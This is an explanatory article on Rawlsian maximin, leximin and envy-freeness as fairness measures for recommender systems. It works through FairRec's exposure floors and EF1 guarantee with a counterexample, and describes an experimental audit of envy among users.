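# Rawlsian maximin and envy-freeness as fairness metrics for recommender systems

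## Recommendations as a distribution, and two tests of whether it is fair

A recommender system is software that searches a catalogue too large to search by hand and picks the few songs, films, news stories, jobs, shops or people that a particular user may want. Users get good or bad suggestions, and sellers, artists and employers gain or lose an audience. Research on the fairness of recommender systems examines how these gains and losses are distributed, and two of its criteria come from outside computer science. Rawlsian maximin, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, ranks distributions by how well the worst-off party does. Envy-freeness, which comes from economics, requires that nobody would prefer somebody else's share to their own.

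### What a recommender hands out

Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describes the standard task in three steps. The system predicts each item's relevance to a user (how much the user would value it), sorts the items by predicted relevance, and shows the top k. Because screens are small, k is usually between 1 and 20. The predictions come from past behaviour, both explicit (stars, likes) and implicit (clicks, purchases). A common method, collaborative filtering, assumes that similar users will like similar items. An "item" is anything the system can recommend, even a person, as when a recruiter's software ranks applicants. The provider is whoever offers the items and benefits when users see them.

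Every recommendation list serves a user and also gives its items exposure, which depends on how often the system shows an item and how near the top of the list it appears. Exposure can be worth money. Rampisela gives the example of a streaming service, where a recommendation leads to a play, which may count towards the artist's royalties.

Recommending a song to Ann doesn't stop a system from recommending it to Ben. Economists call such a good nonrival, and *Fair Production and Allocation of an Excludable Nonrival Good* (Maniquet and Sprumont, 2004) develops a theory of fairness for an economy that contains one. Much of the theory of fair division starts from the opposite case. *Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences* (Bouveret, Endriss and Lang), for instance, assumes that each good goes whole to at most one person. That assumption fails on the user side of a recommender. A system that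 knew everyone's tastes and had no other aim could give every user their best possible list at the same time. Improving one user's list makes another's worse only when there is some other constraint, such as a rule that neglected items must appear somewhere, or a shortage outside the system, like a job with a single vacancy.

Dividing up exposure is a familiar scarce-goods problem, unlike dividing up good lists, because one song can gain a slot only if another loses one. For example, 1,000 users with ten slots each have 10,000 slots in total, an average of two per song in a catalogue of 5,000. If every user sees the same ten songs, the other 4,990 get no exposure.

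### The difference principle, maximin and leximin

Rawls proposed two principles of justice, and the concern for the worst-off is one clause of the second. Gilabert (2015) sets out both in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*. The first principle gives everyone the same scheme of basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions: they must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". The latter condition, called the difference principle, ranks below the basic liberties and fair opportunity in priority. It governs how a society's main institutions distribute income and wealth, and the least advantaged are the class of people with the lowest income and expectations. It is disputed whether a score computed from recommendation lists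 should be called Rawlsian.

What computer scientists took from the principle is its arithmetic. Let $u_i(x)$ be the utility of person $i$, a number for how well that person does, under option $x$. Maximin selects the option whose lowest utility is highest:

$$\max_x \; \min_i \; u_i(x)$$

Rawls also used "maximin" for a rule of choice under uncertainty, but he later said that this rule alone could not justify the difference principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*.

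Leximin refines maximin. It sorts the utilities under each option from lowest to highest, $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$, and compares two options by their lowest values. If those are equal, it compares the second-lowest values, then the third, and so on until a difference appears. Some writers, including Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023, *Operational Research*), call the same rule leximax. Three people and three options are enough for maximin, leximin and the plain average to give different results.

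| Option | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Average | Lowest | Second-lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 10 | 7.0 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 | 4 | 5 |

Option A has the highest average but leaves Ann with 2. Maximin rules out A but can't choose between B and C, because the lowest value under both is 4. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest values and selects C, even though C has the smallest total. It would still select C if Ben's 7 under B were 700. It also makes no difference that Ben is the best-off person under B and the worst-off under C.

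The tie between B and C shows a weakness of maximin as a metric. Utilities of 4, 5 and 5 get the same score as utilities of 4, 9 and 9, so a system could improve greatly for most of its badly served users without changing its score. Petropoulos and colleagues point out more generally that maximin may be insensitive to disadvantaged people other than the very worst-off. Leximin fixes this, but it gives an ordering instead of a single number for a results table.

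### Envy-freeness, and what it does without

Envy-freeness asks for less information. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, credits the criterion to the economist Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1967, and mentions a forerunner: Jan Tinbergen had discussed the same test in 1953 and said that he had developed it in conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. Each person looks at everybody's share and checks whether any of them is better than their own. With $A_i$ for the share that person $i$ receives, Bartkowiak, in *Envy free is fair enough*, writes the condition as

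$$u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_j) \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

The word "envy" is a little misleading, because nobody has to feel envious. Thomson notes that a neutral term for swapping shares might be more accurate. The idea soon spread beyond economics. Ronald Dworkin's 1981 theory of equality of resources relies heavily on it, according to the *Editors' Note* to an essay by the economist Hal Varian assessing Dworkin's use of it.

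Both $u$'s in the inequality carry the subscript $i$, so the test of whether Ann envies Ben compares her valuation of her own list with her valuation of his, and doesn't use Ben's valuations. Suppose Ann values her own list at 6 and Ben's at 3, while Ben values his own list at 2 and Ann's at 1. Neither envies the other. Under maximin, Ben is worse off, with 2 against 6, so if the system can improve only one of the two lists, it should improve Ben's. Now multiply all of Ben's numbers by ten. His preferences are unchanged and there is still no envy, but Ann is now worse off under maximin, with 6 against 20, so the system should improve her list instead.

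Maximin therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, which means having some reason to treat Ben's 2 and Ann's 6 as points on one scale. This difficulty is common in recommenders, since some people give five stars freely and others rarely go above three. Because Bouveret and colleagues assume only that each person can rank bundles of goods, they exclude the Rawlsian criterion but can still use envy-freeness.

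A concern for the worst-off does not always require an outside scale for comparing people's welfare, so the need for one is less clear than the example suggests. Thomson reports that Varian, in 1976, defined this concern using envy alone. The worst-off person is someone whom nobody envies, and helping that person means reducing the number of people he or she envies. Maniquet and Sprumont base their common scale on preferences. They measure a person's welfare by the amount of the nonrival good that, free of charge, she would find as good as what she has, and their axioms then lead to a form of egalitarianism. The philosophical paper *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) grants that the claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare is false on a narrow reading, but defends it on a broader one. The formula that recommender researchers use does require such comparisons, because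 it takes the minimum over a column of numbers.

Envy-freeness does not ensure that anyone gets anything useful. A recommender that shows every user the same useless list is envy-free. So is an allocation that throws all the goods away, which is why Bouveret and colleagues always pair the test with a requirement of efficiency. Both requirements are easy to meet when goods can be finely divided. Thomson shows that an allocation both envy-free and efficient exists under standard assumptions about preferences, and that one way to reach it is to give everyone an equal budget and let them trade. Meeting both may be impossible with indivisible goods, since two people who want the same single object cannot both have it. Economists then use weaker tests, such as envy-freeness up to one item (EF1) or a guaranteed "maximin share".

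### From a principle to a metric

For recommender systems the most explicit statement of both criteria is in a survey. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, write $h$ for a recommendation model, $H$ for the set of models one could choose from, and $C_h(i)$ for what individual $i$ receives under model $h$. Rawlsian maximin fairness is then

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \min_i \; V(C_h(i))$$

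and envy-free fairness is the condition that, for every individual $i$ and every other individual $j$,

$$V_i(C_h(i)) \ge V_i(C_h(j))$$

The maximin definition uses one value function $V$ for everybody, while the envy definition gives each individual a personal $V_i$, which reflects the point about interpersonal comparison. (A later passage of the survey, on metrics, mistakenly reverses the envy inequality.) Anyone who knows the valuations can check a single model for envy, but checking the maximin definition requires comparing the model with the others in $H$. A model whose lowest utility is 4 fails the definition if another model in $H$ reaches 6. Researchers who report the minimum utility as a score can therefore say only which of two systems does better by the worst-off.

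Neither formula produces a number until somebody has filled in the symbols, and this takes at least six decisions.

Both tests require a choice about whose outcomes count. The index $i$ can run over users, items, or both, and Wang and colleagues treat providers as groups of items. They also warn that fairness to users and fairness to items can conflict. Maximin is easy to apply to items as well as users, but an envy test among items needs a substitute for preferences, because an item such as a song has none.

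A user's utility is often the summed relevance of the items in their list. Another common choice is a ranking score such as NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives less credit to items further down the list and divides the result by the score of the best possible ranking for that user. Whether to divide is a moral question, because it affects whether a user whose tastes the catalogue hardly covers counts as badly off. Suppose the catalogue's best list has a summed relevance of 6 for Ann but only 2 for Ben, and each receives their best list. Ben is worse off by summed relevance, but both have a perfect NDCG of 1, so neither is worse off by that measure.

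An item's utility may be its exposure alone or its impact, which is exposure weighted by relevance. For example, 100 showings to users for whom the item's relevance is 0.01 give an impact of 1, while 10 showings at a relevance of 0.5 give an impact of 5. Wang and colleagues warn that a system judged only on exposure could meet its target by showing neglected items to inactive users. They also warn that a system judged only on accuracy could keep its accuracy high by showing neglected items less.

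Evaluators can measure envy with predicted or true relevance, and the choice can determine the result in advance. Suppose a system gives each user the k items with the highest predicted relevance for that user, and an evaluator then measures envy with the same predictions. Measured envy is zero for everyone, because no other list of k items can have a higher predicted sum. This holds however wrong the predictions are, so even a user whose preferences the system has badly misjudged counts as free of envy. True preferences would expose the error, but they are hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues observe that one would have to know how a user would have liked a list they never saw, which records of past behaviour do not show. Rampisela adds that these records are incomplete, and that evaluators usually count unrated items as irrelevant, which makes a system look less effective than it is.

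The outcome $C_h(i)$ may refer to one list or to many. With two sellers and one slot, no single list can treat the sellers equally, but alternating them over a day can. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call fairness within one list single fairness and fairness across many lists amortized fairness, and found that most researchers worked with the amortized kind. They also point out that two users can have equal averages over time while one gets steady service and the other gets an erratic mix of good and bad.

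Maximin can favor different people depending on whether it is applied to individuals or to groups. Suppose one group has members with utilities 1 and 9, and another has members with utilities 4 and 4. The group averages are 5 and 4, so maximin over groups would direct help to the second group. Maximin over individuals would direct it to the person with utility 1, who belongs to the better-off group. Rawls wrote about a class, so the group version is closer to his text, but it depends on someone having chosen the right groups.

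The last decision is how to combine the values. The literal reading of maximin is the minimum, which Wang and colleagues consider too vulnerable to noise. One user with an odd history can determine the score of a whole platform. Some researchers therefore average the utilities of the bottom n%, which is steadier and no longer concerns the worst-off individual. For envy, the usual summary takes the amount by which each user $i$ would prefer each other user's list, counts it as zero where there is no such preference, and averages over all ordered pairs of the $n$ users:

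$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \max\big(u_i(A_j) - u_i(A_i),\, 0\big)$$

If one of 100 users envies each of the other 99 by 5 points and nobody else envies anyone, mean envy is 495 divided by 9,900, or 0.05. The mean is the same if every user envies every other by 0.05, but the share of users free of envy is 99% in the first case and zero in the second. Mean envy also lacks the advantage that envy-freeness had over maximin, because it adds Ann's points of envy to Ben's, so multiplying Ben's numbers by ten multiplies his weight in the total by ten.

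Researchers have used the share of envy-free users as a metric for group recommendation, where one list must serve several people, such as a family choosing films. Under Foley's definition, nobody in the family can envy anybody else, because they all receive the same list. Wang and colleagues instead use a definition from work by Serbos, in which a user is envy-free for an item if their rating of it falls within a set top percentage of the group's ratings. This test compares one person's rating with other people's, a comparison that economists valued envy-freeness for avoiding.

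Such decisions depend on a view about who has a claim to what, and researchers seldom argue for the view they adopt. In *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not make clear which normative claim they were addressing or who was making it.

Both criteria were rare in the literature that Wang and colleagues surveyed in 2022. Of the more than sixty papers they reviewed, they listed three under Rawlsian maximin, all from 2021, and four under envy-freeness, one from 2017, one from 2020 and two from 2022. Most of the rest required either similar outcomes for different groups and similar individuals, or outcomes in proportion to merit. The maximin count somewhat understates how many papers had used the minimum, because they classified three papers on group recommendation under a different concept, although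 these scored lists by "least misery", the lowest utility in the group. Two of the maximin papers concern items and the third concerns both items and users. Three of the envy-freeness papers concern users and the fourth concerns both.

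## FairRec: a minimum of exposure for sellers and limited envy among customers

In *FairRec* (2020), Patro, Biswas and colleagues treat recommendation as the division of indivisible goods, and they describe their work as the first to approach two-sided fairness that way. Of the four envy-freeness papers that Wang and colleagues list, *FairRec* is the only one that concerns both users and items. It is also their only example of maximin-share fairness.

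FairRec starts from the problem that the standard method, top-k, can concentrate exposure on a few providers. It proposes a minimum of exposure for every provider, with the resulting loss shared fairly among users. It compares this to a minimum wage, which puts a floor under earnings without making them equal. It argues that fully equal exposure could badly hurt the quality of recommendations and discourage providers from improving what they offer.

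### Two standards for goods that cannot be split

Exact envy-freeness is often impossible when indivisible goods must all be handed out, and *Fair allocation of a multiset of indivisible items* (2022) credits the economist Eric Budish with a common substitute, envy-freeness up to one item (EF1). Person $i$ may prefer person $j$'s bundle, as long as the preference disappears once some single item $g$ leaves that bundle:

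$$u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}) \quad \text{for some } g \in A_j$$

EF1 can be lenient. Suppose Ann and Ben both value one song at 10 and two others at 2 each. If Ann gets the best song and one of the others, and Ben gets the third, the allocation satisfies EF1 because Ann's bundle without the best song is worth 2, the same as Ben's. Most people would find it fairer to give Ben both of the lesser songs, and *Fair allocation of a multiset of indivisible items* makes this point with a similar three-item case.

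Budish also defined the maximin share. Imagine that one person divides all the goods into as many bundles as there are people and then receives the worst bundle. The maximin share is the most that this person can secure:

$$\text{MMS}_i = \max_A \min_j \, u_i(A_j)$$

If Ann shares four songs with one other person and values them at 6, 3, 2 and 1, her best division puts the 6 in one bundle and the rest in the other. Both bundles are worth 6, so her maximin share is 6. The standard sets Ann's threshold using only her own values, so despite its name, it doesn't require an interpersonal comparison.

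FairRec applies EF1 to users and the maximin share to providers. Let there be $m$ users, $n$ items and $k$ slots per list. Patro and colleagues count each item as one provider and assume that users pay equal attention to every position in a list. From a provider's point of view, the goods are then $mk$ identical slots. Nobody can divide these into $n$ bundles in which the smallest has more than

$$\ell = \left\lfloor \frac{mk}{n} \right\rfloor$$

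slots, where the brackets mean rounding down. This number is every provider's maximin share, and FairRec uses it as the exposure floor.

### Picking in turns

The algorithm has two phases. The first makes $\ell$ copies of every item and lets users take turns in a fixed, arbitrary order. On each turn, a user receives the item with the highest predicted relevance for them that they do not already have and that still has copies left. The phase ends when the copies run out or when a user has nothing they can take on their turn. The second phase lifts the limit on copies and resumes with the next user in the order. It ends when every list has $k$ items.

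The limit on copies protects the less popular providers. Once $\ell$ users have a hit song, the others must move on to something else.

Patro and colleagues state that, for $k < n \le mk$, FairRec guarantees that every user receives exactly $k$ items and that the lists are EF1 for all users. It also guarantees that at least $n-k$ providers reach the floor and that every provider gets some exposure.

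The guarantee for providers is easy to check. If the first phase stops because the copies have run out, every provider has exposure $\ell$. If it stops because Cleo has nothing left to pick, every item missing from her list has run out of copies and so has reached the floor $\ell$. Her list has at most $k$ items, so at least $n-k$ providers are at the floor, and each of the others has at least one exposure from being on her list.

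The argument for EF1 is a standard one about picking in turns. Suppose Ann picks before Ben. She never envies him, because in every round she could have had whatever he took. He may envy her, but only because of her head start. *Fair Allocation of goods and chores* (2023) explains that removing Ann's first pick makes Ben the hypothetical first picker. Let $a_r$ and $b_r$ be their picks in round $r$ of $R$. Ben chose $b_r$ before Ann chose $a_{r+1}$, so

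$$u_{\text{Ben}}(b_r) \ge u_{\text{Ben}}(a_{r+1}) \quad \text{for } r = 1, \dots, R-1$$

Adding these inequalities shows that Ben values his own bundle at least as highly as Ann's without $a_1$, which is EF1.

The addition only works if the value of a list is the sum of the values of its items. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) shows that without this condition, picking in turns can fail to produce EF1 even for two people. FairRec meets the condition because it defines a user's utility as summed relevance. Real users may value lists differently. For example, someone who gets five versions of the same song probably values the fifth less than the first.

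The argument also assumes that Ben could have taken $a_{r+1}$ when he chose $b_r$. But he may already have a copy of that item, and FairRec forbids duplicates. Patro and colleagues overlook this in their proof, and the guarantee for users is false in general. Three users, six songs and lists of four are enough for a counterexample. There are two copies of each song, and Ben picks first. He values P and Q at 10, A and B at 9, and C and D at 0. Ann's favorites are A, B, P and Q, in that order, and Cleo's are A, B, C and D.

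| Round | Ben | Ann | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | A | A |
| 2 | Q | B | B |
| 3 | C | P | C |
| 4 | D | Q | D |

After two rounds Ben has P and Q, and the others have taken both copies of A and B, so he gets C and D. His list is worth 20 to him, and Ann's is worth 38 to him. Ann's list would still be worth 28 to him without its best song, so EF1 fails even though Ben picked first in every round.

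EF1 would have held here if Ann had received A, B, D and P, Ben had received A, C, P and Q, and Cleo had received B, C, D and Q, which also uses every copy. In *Unified Fair Allocation of Goods and Chores via Copies*, Gafni, Huang and colleagues (2021) report that EF1 allocations always exist for goods with copies when nobody may hold two copies of the same good. They credit this result to Arpita Biswas, one of FairRec's authors, and Siddharth Barman. Their model, unlike FairRec's, does not fix the length of each person's list. Simple turn-taking caused the failure in the example, but it is unclear how often this matters on real data, because Patro and colleagues report average envy and not the share of user pairs that satisfy EF1.

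### The scores

Patro and colleagues score providers in three ways. The share of satisfied providers is the fraction whose exposure $E_p$ reaches the floor:

$$H = \frac{1}{n} \, \big|\{p : E_p \ge \ell\}\big|$$

The second score is the entropy of exposure, which measures how evenly the system spreads it:

$$Z = -\sum_p \frac{E_p}{mk} \log_n \frac{E_p}{mk}$$

It is 1 when all items have equal exposure and 0 when one item has all of it, so higher values are fairer. Wang and colleagues' survey mistakenly reverses this. Exposure loss, the third score, is the average fraction of its top-k exposure that each provider loses, with gains counted as zero.

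The FairRec paper defines a user's utility, $\phi_u$, as the summed relevance of their list divided by that of their best possible list, so $\phi_u$ is 1 under top-k. It reports the mean and standard deviation of $\phi_u$, along with mean average envy, which is the usual average over ordered pairs of users, computed from $\phi_u$. Dividing by each user's best list removes one problem with averaging envy, because multiplying all of Ben's relevance scores by ten no longer changes his weight in the total.

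Mean envy is an average over the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of $m$ users, but the paper's printed formula divides by $n(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of providers. Using the printed formula would overstate mean envy by a factor of about 171 on the paper's Google Local data and understate it by a factor of about 87 on its Last.fm data.

### Results on Google Local and Last.fm

The Google Local data contain 25,686 reviews and cover 11,172 users in New York City and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan. For these data, Patro and colleagues predicted relevance in two ways, by dividing a business's average rating by its distance from the user and by using latent factorization, a common method that infers tastes from past ratings. They used only factorization for the Last.fm data, which record how often 1,892 users played 17,632 artists.

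Top-k lists of 20 items produced very uneven exposure. The least-exposed half of providers received 32% of all exposure on Google Local with the distance-based scores, 5% with factorization, and 11% on Last.fm.

Patro and colleagues also compared FairRec with random lists, lists that were half top-k and half random, and a method called poorest-k, which shows users the items with the least exposure so far. FairRec and poorest-k did best on the share of satisfied providers, and FairRec came close to poorest-k on evenness. With FairRec, providers' average loss of exposure compared with top-k was as high as 20%. This average includes providers who lost nothing, so the most popular ones lost more.

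Users fared much better under FairRec than under random lists or poorest-k, which ignore their tastes. Most of these results appear only as curves, but an extended version of the paper, *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (Biswas, Patro and colleagues, 2022), gives some numbers. With distance-based scores on Google Local, lists of 20 and a floor set at half the maximin share, mean utility was 0.983, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The average user thus lost less than 2% of the predicted relevance available under top-k. This was the easiest of the three cases, though, because top-k already spread exposure fairly widely.

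Mean average envy was also close to that of top-k, which is exactly zero. The comparison shows that FairRec's floor created little envy, but it does not show that users were content with their lists, because Patro and colleagues computed envy from the same predicted relevance that the algorithm used to choose the items. Google Local has only 2.3 reviews per user, so many of the predictions rest on very little. (Other researchers have since developed a way to audit envy against users' true preferences.)

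Low envy does not show that customers share the loss of utility fairly either, although FairRec uses it for that purpose. If the system removes ten favorites from Ben's list and recommends each to a different person, he may lose half his utility without preferring any one of their lists to his own. The standard deviation of utility would reflect this unequal loss.

### How much the floor demands

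The ratio of slots to items determines whether the floor is demanding or has no effect. With 20-item lists, Google Local has 223,440 slots, so the floor is 261 showings for each of its 855 businesses. Meeting it takes 223,155 slots, which leaves 285, about one in 800, to distribute by relevance. This floor comes very close to equal exposure, which Patro and colleagues had rejected as too harsh.

Biswas and colleagues therefore let a platform lower the minimum exposure to $\lfloor \alpha mk/n \rfloor$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives top-k recommendations. As they raised $\alpha$, exposure became more even and popular providers lost more of it. At $\alpha = 1$, these losses were close to those under poorest-k. Raising $\alpha$ reduced users' utility slightly and hardly changed their envy.

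The extended paper also gives a tighter bound, under which the share of providers who miss the floor is at most the floor divided by $m+1$. When the floor is the full maximin share, this hardly improves on $n-k$, guaranteeing the floor to 836 Google Local businesses instead of 835. The improvement is larger at lower floors. At half the maximin share, the bound guarantees the floor to 846 businesses, or 98.9%, and the measured share with distance-based scores was 99%.

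Biswas and colleagues also tried varying the minimum exposure with a provider's rating, so that a business with five stars was entitled to the full maximin share and one with 3.2 stars to 60% of it. FairRec met all of these minimums. This rule rewards merit and gives the lowest-rated businesses the least protection.

On Last.fm the floor has the opposite problem. With lists of nine there are 17,028 slots for 17,632 artists, so the maximin share rounds down to zero and every system has a perfect share of satisfied providers, even one that shows all users the same nine artists and leaves the other 17,623 with no exposure. FairRec makes no copies in its first phase and returns the top-k lists. Its guarantee of some exposure for everyone doesn't apply, because $n$ exceeds $mk$ and at least 604 artists must go unseen. The floor is one showing for lists of 10 to 18 and two for lists of 19 or 20,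 which is little protection on a platform with 1,892 users.

Rounding matters a lot here. Wang and colleagues describe the threshold as the average exposure, which is 0.97 for lists of nine. By that standard every unseen artist would count as unsatisfied.

The share of satisfied providers, $H$, also differs from the lowest exposure, which maximin compares. If 1% of providers miss a floor of 261, $H$ is 0.99 whether they have 260 showings each or only one. A perfect score guarantees maximin for exposure only when $\alpha$ is 1, because the floor is then the highest minimum that any system could achieve. With a lower $\alpha$, a perfect score means only that every provider reached a floor that the platform chose. Maximin cannot distinguish between systems for nine-item lists on Last.fm, because the lowest exposure is zero under all of them. Leximin could still distinguish a system with 604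 unseen artists from one with 17,623.

### FairRecPlus and later work

Biswas and colleagues also present a variant called FairRecPlus, which reduces envy by letting users exchange lists. After each round of picking, it builds an envy graph, which has an arrow from each user to everyone they envy. If Ann envies Ben, Ben envies Cleo and Cleo envies Ann, the arrows form a loop. Each then takes the list of the person they envy, so all three are better off. The algorithm repeats this until no loops remain.

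FairRecPlus lowered mean envy in the experiments and changed little else. In the Google Local setting described above, mean utility rose from 0.9834 to 0.9841 and its standard deviation from 0.0167 to 0.0169. But FairRecPlus's worst-case computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of users, whereas FairRec's grows in proportion to that number. Exchanging lists also does not repair the counterexample to EF1, because Ann and Cleo both have their four favorite songs there and envy nobody, so Ben's envy is not part of any loop.

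Both algorithms need all the users at once, which suits a batch of promotional emails better than a site that people visit at different times. Both also treat the twentieth slot as equal to the first, so a provider could reach the minimum exposure entirely through slots that few people look at. This complicates comparisons with methods that rank items. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) compares FairRec with an approach based on welfare functions, and has to treat the order in which FairRec lists items as a ranking.

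Later evidence suggests that exposure floors can reduce user utility by far more than 2%. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) searched directly for the lists with the highest user utility that still met an exposure floor for providers. On three datasets, the highest achievable floor barely reduced utility when each user received one item, as earlier researchers had found, but it reduced mean utility by 15–25% when each user received ten. They explain that when each user has one slot and users far outnumber providers, almost every provider is close to the first choice of enough users to meet the floor. With longer lists, each provider must be shown more times, so the system has to include users who are less interested. FairRec's small loss came with even longer lists, but its floor was half the maximum, and top-k had already given the least-exposed half of businesses in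 its catalogue nearly a third of the exposure.

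## Auditing whether users would prefer other users' recommendations

FairRec's low envy scores depend on the platform's own predictions. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) points out that such scores cannot guarantee fairness to users without separate evidence that the predictions match what users want, and proposes an audit that collects this evidence by experiment.

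Most earlier audits compared what different groups of users received. Datta and colleagues, for example, found in 2015 that women received fewer online ads for high-paying jobs than equally qualified men. But a difference between groups does not always mean worse treatment, because the groups may want different things. Comparing the groups' satisfaction would account for this, but it requires an interpersonal comparison, which an envy audit avoids.

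### What Ann would have thought of Ben's recommendations

To find out whether Ann envies Ben, the auditor must sometimes show her what the system would have shown him in the same context, such as after the same song or search query, and record her reaction.

Each user $m$ has a policy $\pi^m$, where $\pi^m(a|x)$ is the probability that the system recommends item $a$ in context $x$. An "item" here can also be a whole list. Let $q^m(x)$ be how often user $m$ is in context $x$, and let $\rho^m(a|x)$ be their expected satisfaction with $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The utility of any policy $\pi$ to this user is

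$$u^m(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_a q^m(x)\, \pi(a|x)\, \rho^m(a|x)$$

Do and colleagues call a system $\epsilon$-envy-free if, for all users $m$ and $n$,

$$u^m(\pi^n) \le u^m(\pi^m) + \epsilon$$

If satisfaction means the chance of a "like", setting $\epsilon$ to 0.05 ignores envy worth up to five extra likes per hundred recommendations.

Checking every pair of users is impractical on a large platform, so a relaxed definition allows some envy. A user is $(\epsilon, \gamma)$-envious if they would gain more than $\epsilon$ from more than a fraction $\gamma$ of all users' policies. The system is $(\epsilon, \gamma, \lambda)$-envy-free if at most a fraction $\lambda$ of users are envious in this sense. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1, a tenth of users may envy everybody else, and each remaining user may envy up to a tenth of the others.

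### Why the best list for everyone leaves no envy

Songs and films are not scarce, so a system that knew everyone's tastes could give each user the policy $\pi^{m,*}$ that is best for them. Nobody would then envy anybody:

$$u^m(\pi^{m,*}) = \max_\pi u^m(\pi) \ge u^m(\pi^{n,*})$$

The same system also satisfies maximin. No system can give a user more than their own maximum, so none can raise the worst-off user's utility above the lowest of these maxima. For the same reason, it satisfies leximin and has the highest total utility. These results don't depend on how Ann's numbers compare with Ben's, because rescaling either set leaves each person's best policy unchanged.

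Envy among users is therefore a sign that something has kept the system from giving people their best recommendations. Do and colleagues list several possible causes. The prediction model may be too simple to capture unusual tastes, or the platform may have better data on some users than on others. Sponsors may pay to promote items to people who do not want them. The platform may also have imposed a rule on the recommendations, and some rules meant to ensure fairness create envy.

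A rule that requires equal utility for all users can create envy. Suppose Ann and Cleo have the same favorite song, worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.5 to Cleo, and Ann's second favorite is worth 0.5 to her. The system can equalize their utilities by giving Cleo the favorite and Ann her second favorite. Ann then envies Cleo, and Cleo is no better off than if both had received the favorite. Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally because the lowest utility is 0.5 in both, while leximin prefers the one in which Ann also gets her favorite.

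Do and colleagues measured this effect on data from Last.fm and from the film-rating site MovieLens. They added a large penalty for unequal utility and computed the best policies from the users' simulated true preferences, so prediction errors did not affect the results. "Average envy" in the table is the average of each user's largest envy, whereas FairRec's measure averages envy over all pairs of users.

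| | Last.fm, best lists | Last.fm, equal utility | MovieLens, best lists | MovieLens, equal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 1,726 | 1,552 | 1,761 | 1,671 |
| Average envy | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Users with envy above 0.05 | 0% | 61% | 0% | 13% |

Rules about item exposure can also create envy, depending on how they treat different users. Parity of exposure gives each category of items a share of every user's recommendations equal to its share of the catalogue. If the system then finds the best policy for each user, no user envies another, because all policies obey the same limits and the system could have given each user any other user's policy.

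Equity of exposure sets a category's share by its relevance to the individual user, so the limits differ between users. Do and colleagues give an example with four items in two categories, here two folk songs and two jazz songs:

| | Folk 1 | Folk 2 | Jazz 1 | Jazz 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Relevance to Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shown to Ann | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
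| Shown to Ben | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Jazz makes up 1.5 of Ann's total relevance of 2.5, so it gets 60% of her recommendations, and the system always picks the better jazz song. Her utility is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.88$, but Ben's policy would give her 0.92. Ben's position is the mirror image, so both would gain by swapping policies. This happens because Ann's liking for Jazz 2 raises her share of jazz, even though the system never plays her that song. Under parity, each genre would get half of the recommendations, and both users would have a utility of 0.9.

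In AIhub's *Interview with Virginie Do* (2022), Do summarized the result by saying that envy-freeness for users is compatible with fairness constraints for content producers. The theorem supports this for parity, but not for exposure proportional to relevance.

### Testing one user

The audit is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each only by playing it. Here the machines are policies, and the payout is Ann's reaction. Ann's own policy is the baseline. The algorithm, called OCEF (Online Certification of Envy-Freeness), keeps an estimate of Ann's utility under each policy, with a confidence interval around it, and repeats these steps:

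1. Pick one of the remaining comparison policies, for example at random.
2. Show Ann a recommendation from it, unless the estimate for her own policy is less precise than that for some other policy, or the trial might break a limit on lost satisfaction. In either case, show her a normal recommendation.
3. Record her reaction and update the confidence interval.
4. Drop every comparison policy whose upper bound is no higher than the lower bound for Ann's own policy plus $\epsilon$.
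5. Report envy if some policy's lower bound is above the upper bound for Ann's own. Report no envy beyond $\epsilon$ if no comparison policies remain. Otherwise, continue.

Suppose the interval for Ann's own policy is 0.58 to 0.62 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The algorithm drops Ben's policy if its interval is 0.55 to 0.61, because the upper bound is below 0.63, which is Ann's lower bound plus $\epsilon$. It keeps Cleo's policy if its interval is 0.60 to 0.66. If further trials narrow Cleo's interval to 0.63 to 0.65, the audit reports envy because the lower bound is above Ann's upper bound of 0.62.

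The limit on lost satisfaction requires Ann's average expected utility during the audit to stay above a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what her own policy would give her:

$$\mu_{k_1} + \mu_{k_2} + \dots + \mu_{k_t} \ge (1-\alpha)\, t\, \mu_0$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps so far, $\mu_0$ is the utility of her own policy and $\mu_{k_s}$ is the utility of the policy used at step $s$. If $\mu_0$ is 0.6, the other policies each have utility 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the average utility must stay at or above 0.54, so at most one recommendation in five can come from another user's policy. The true utilities are unknown, so the algorithm uses pessimistic estimates.

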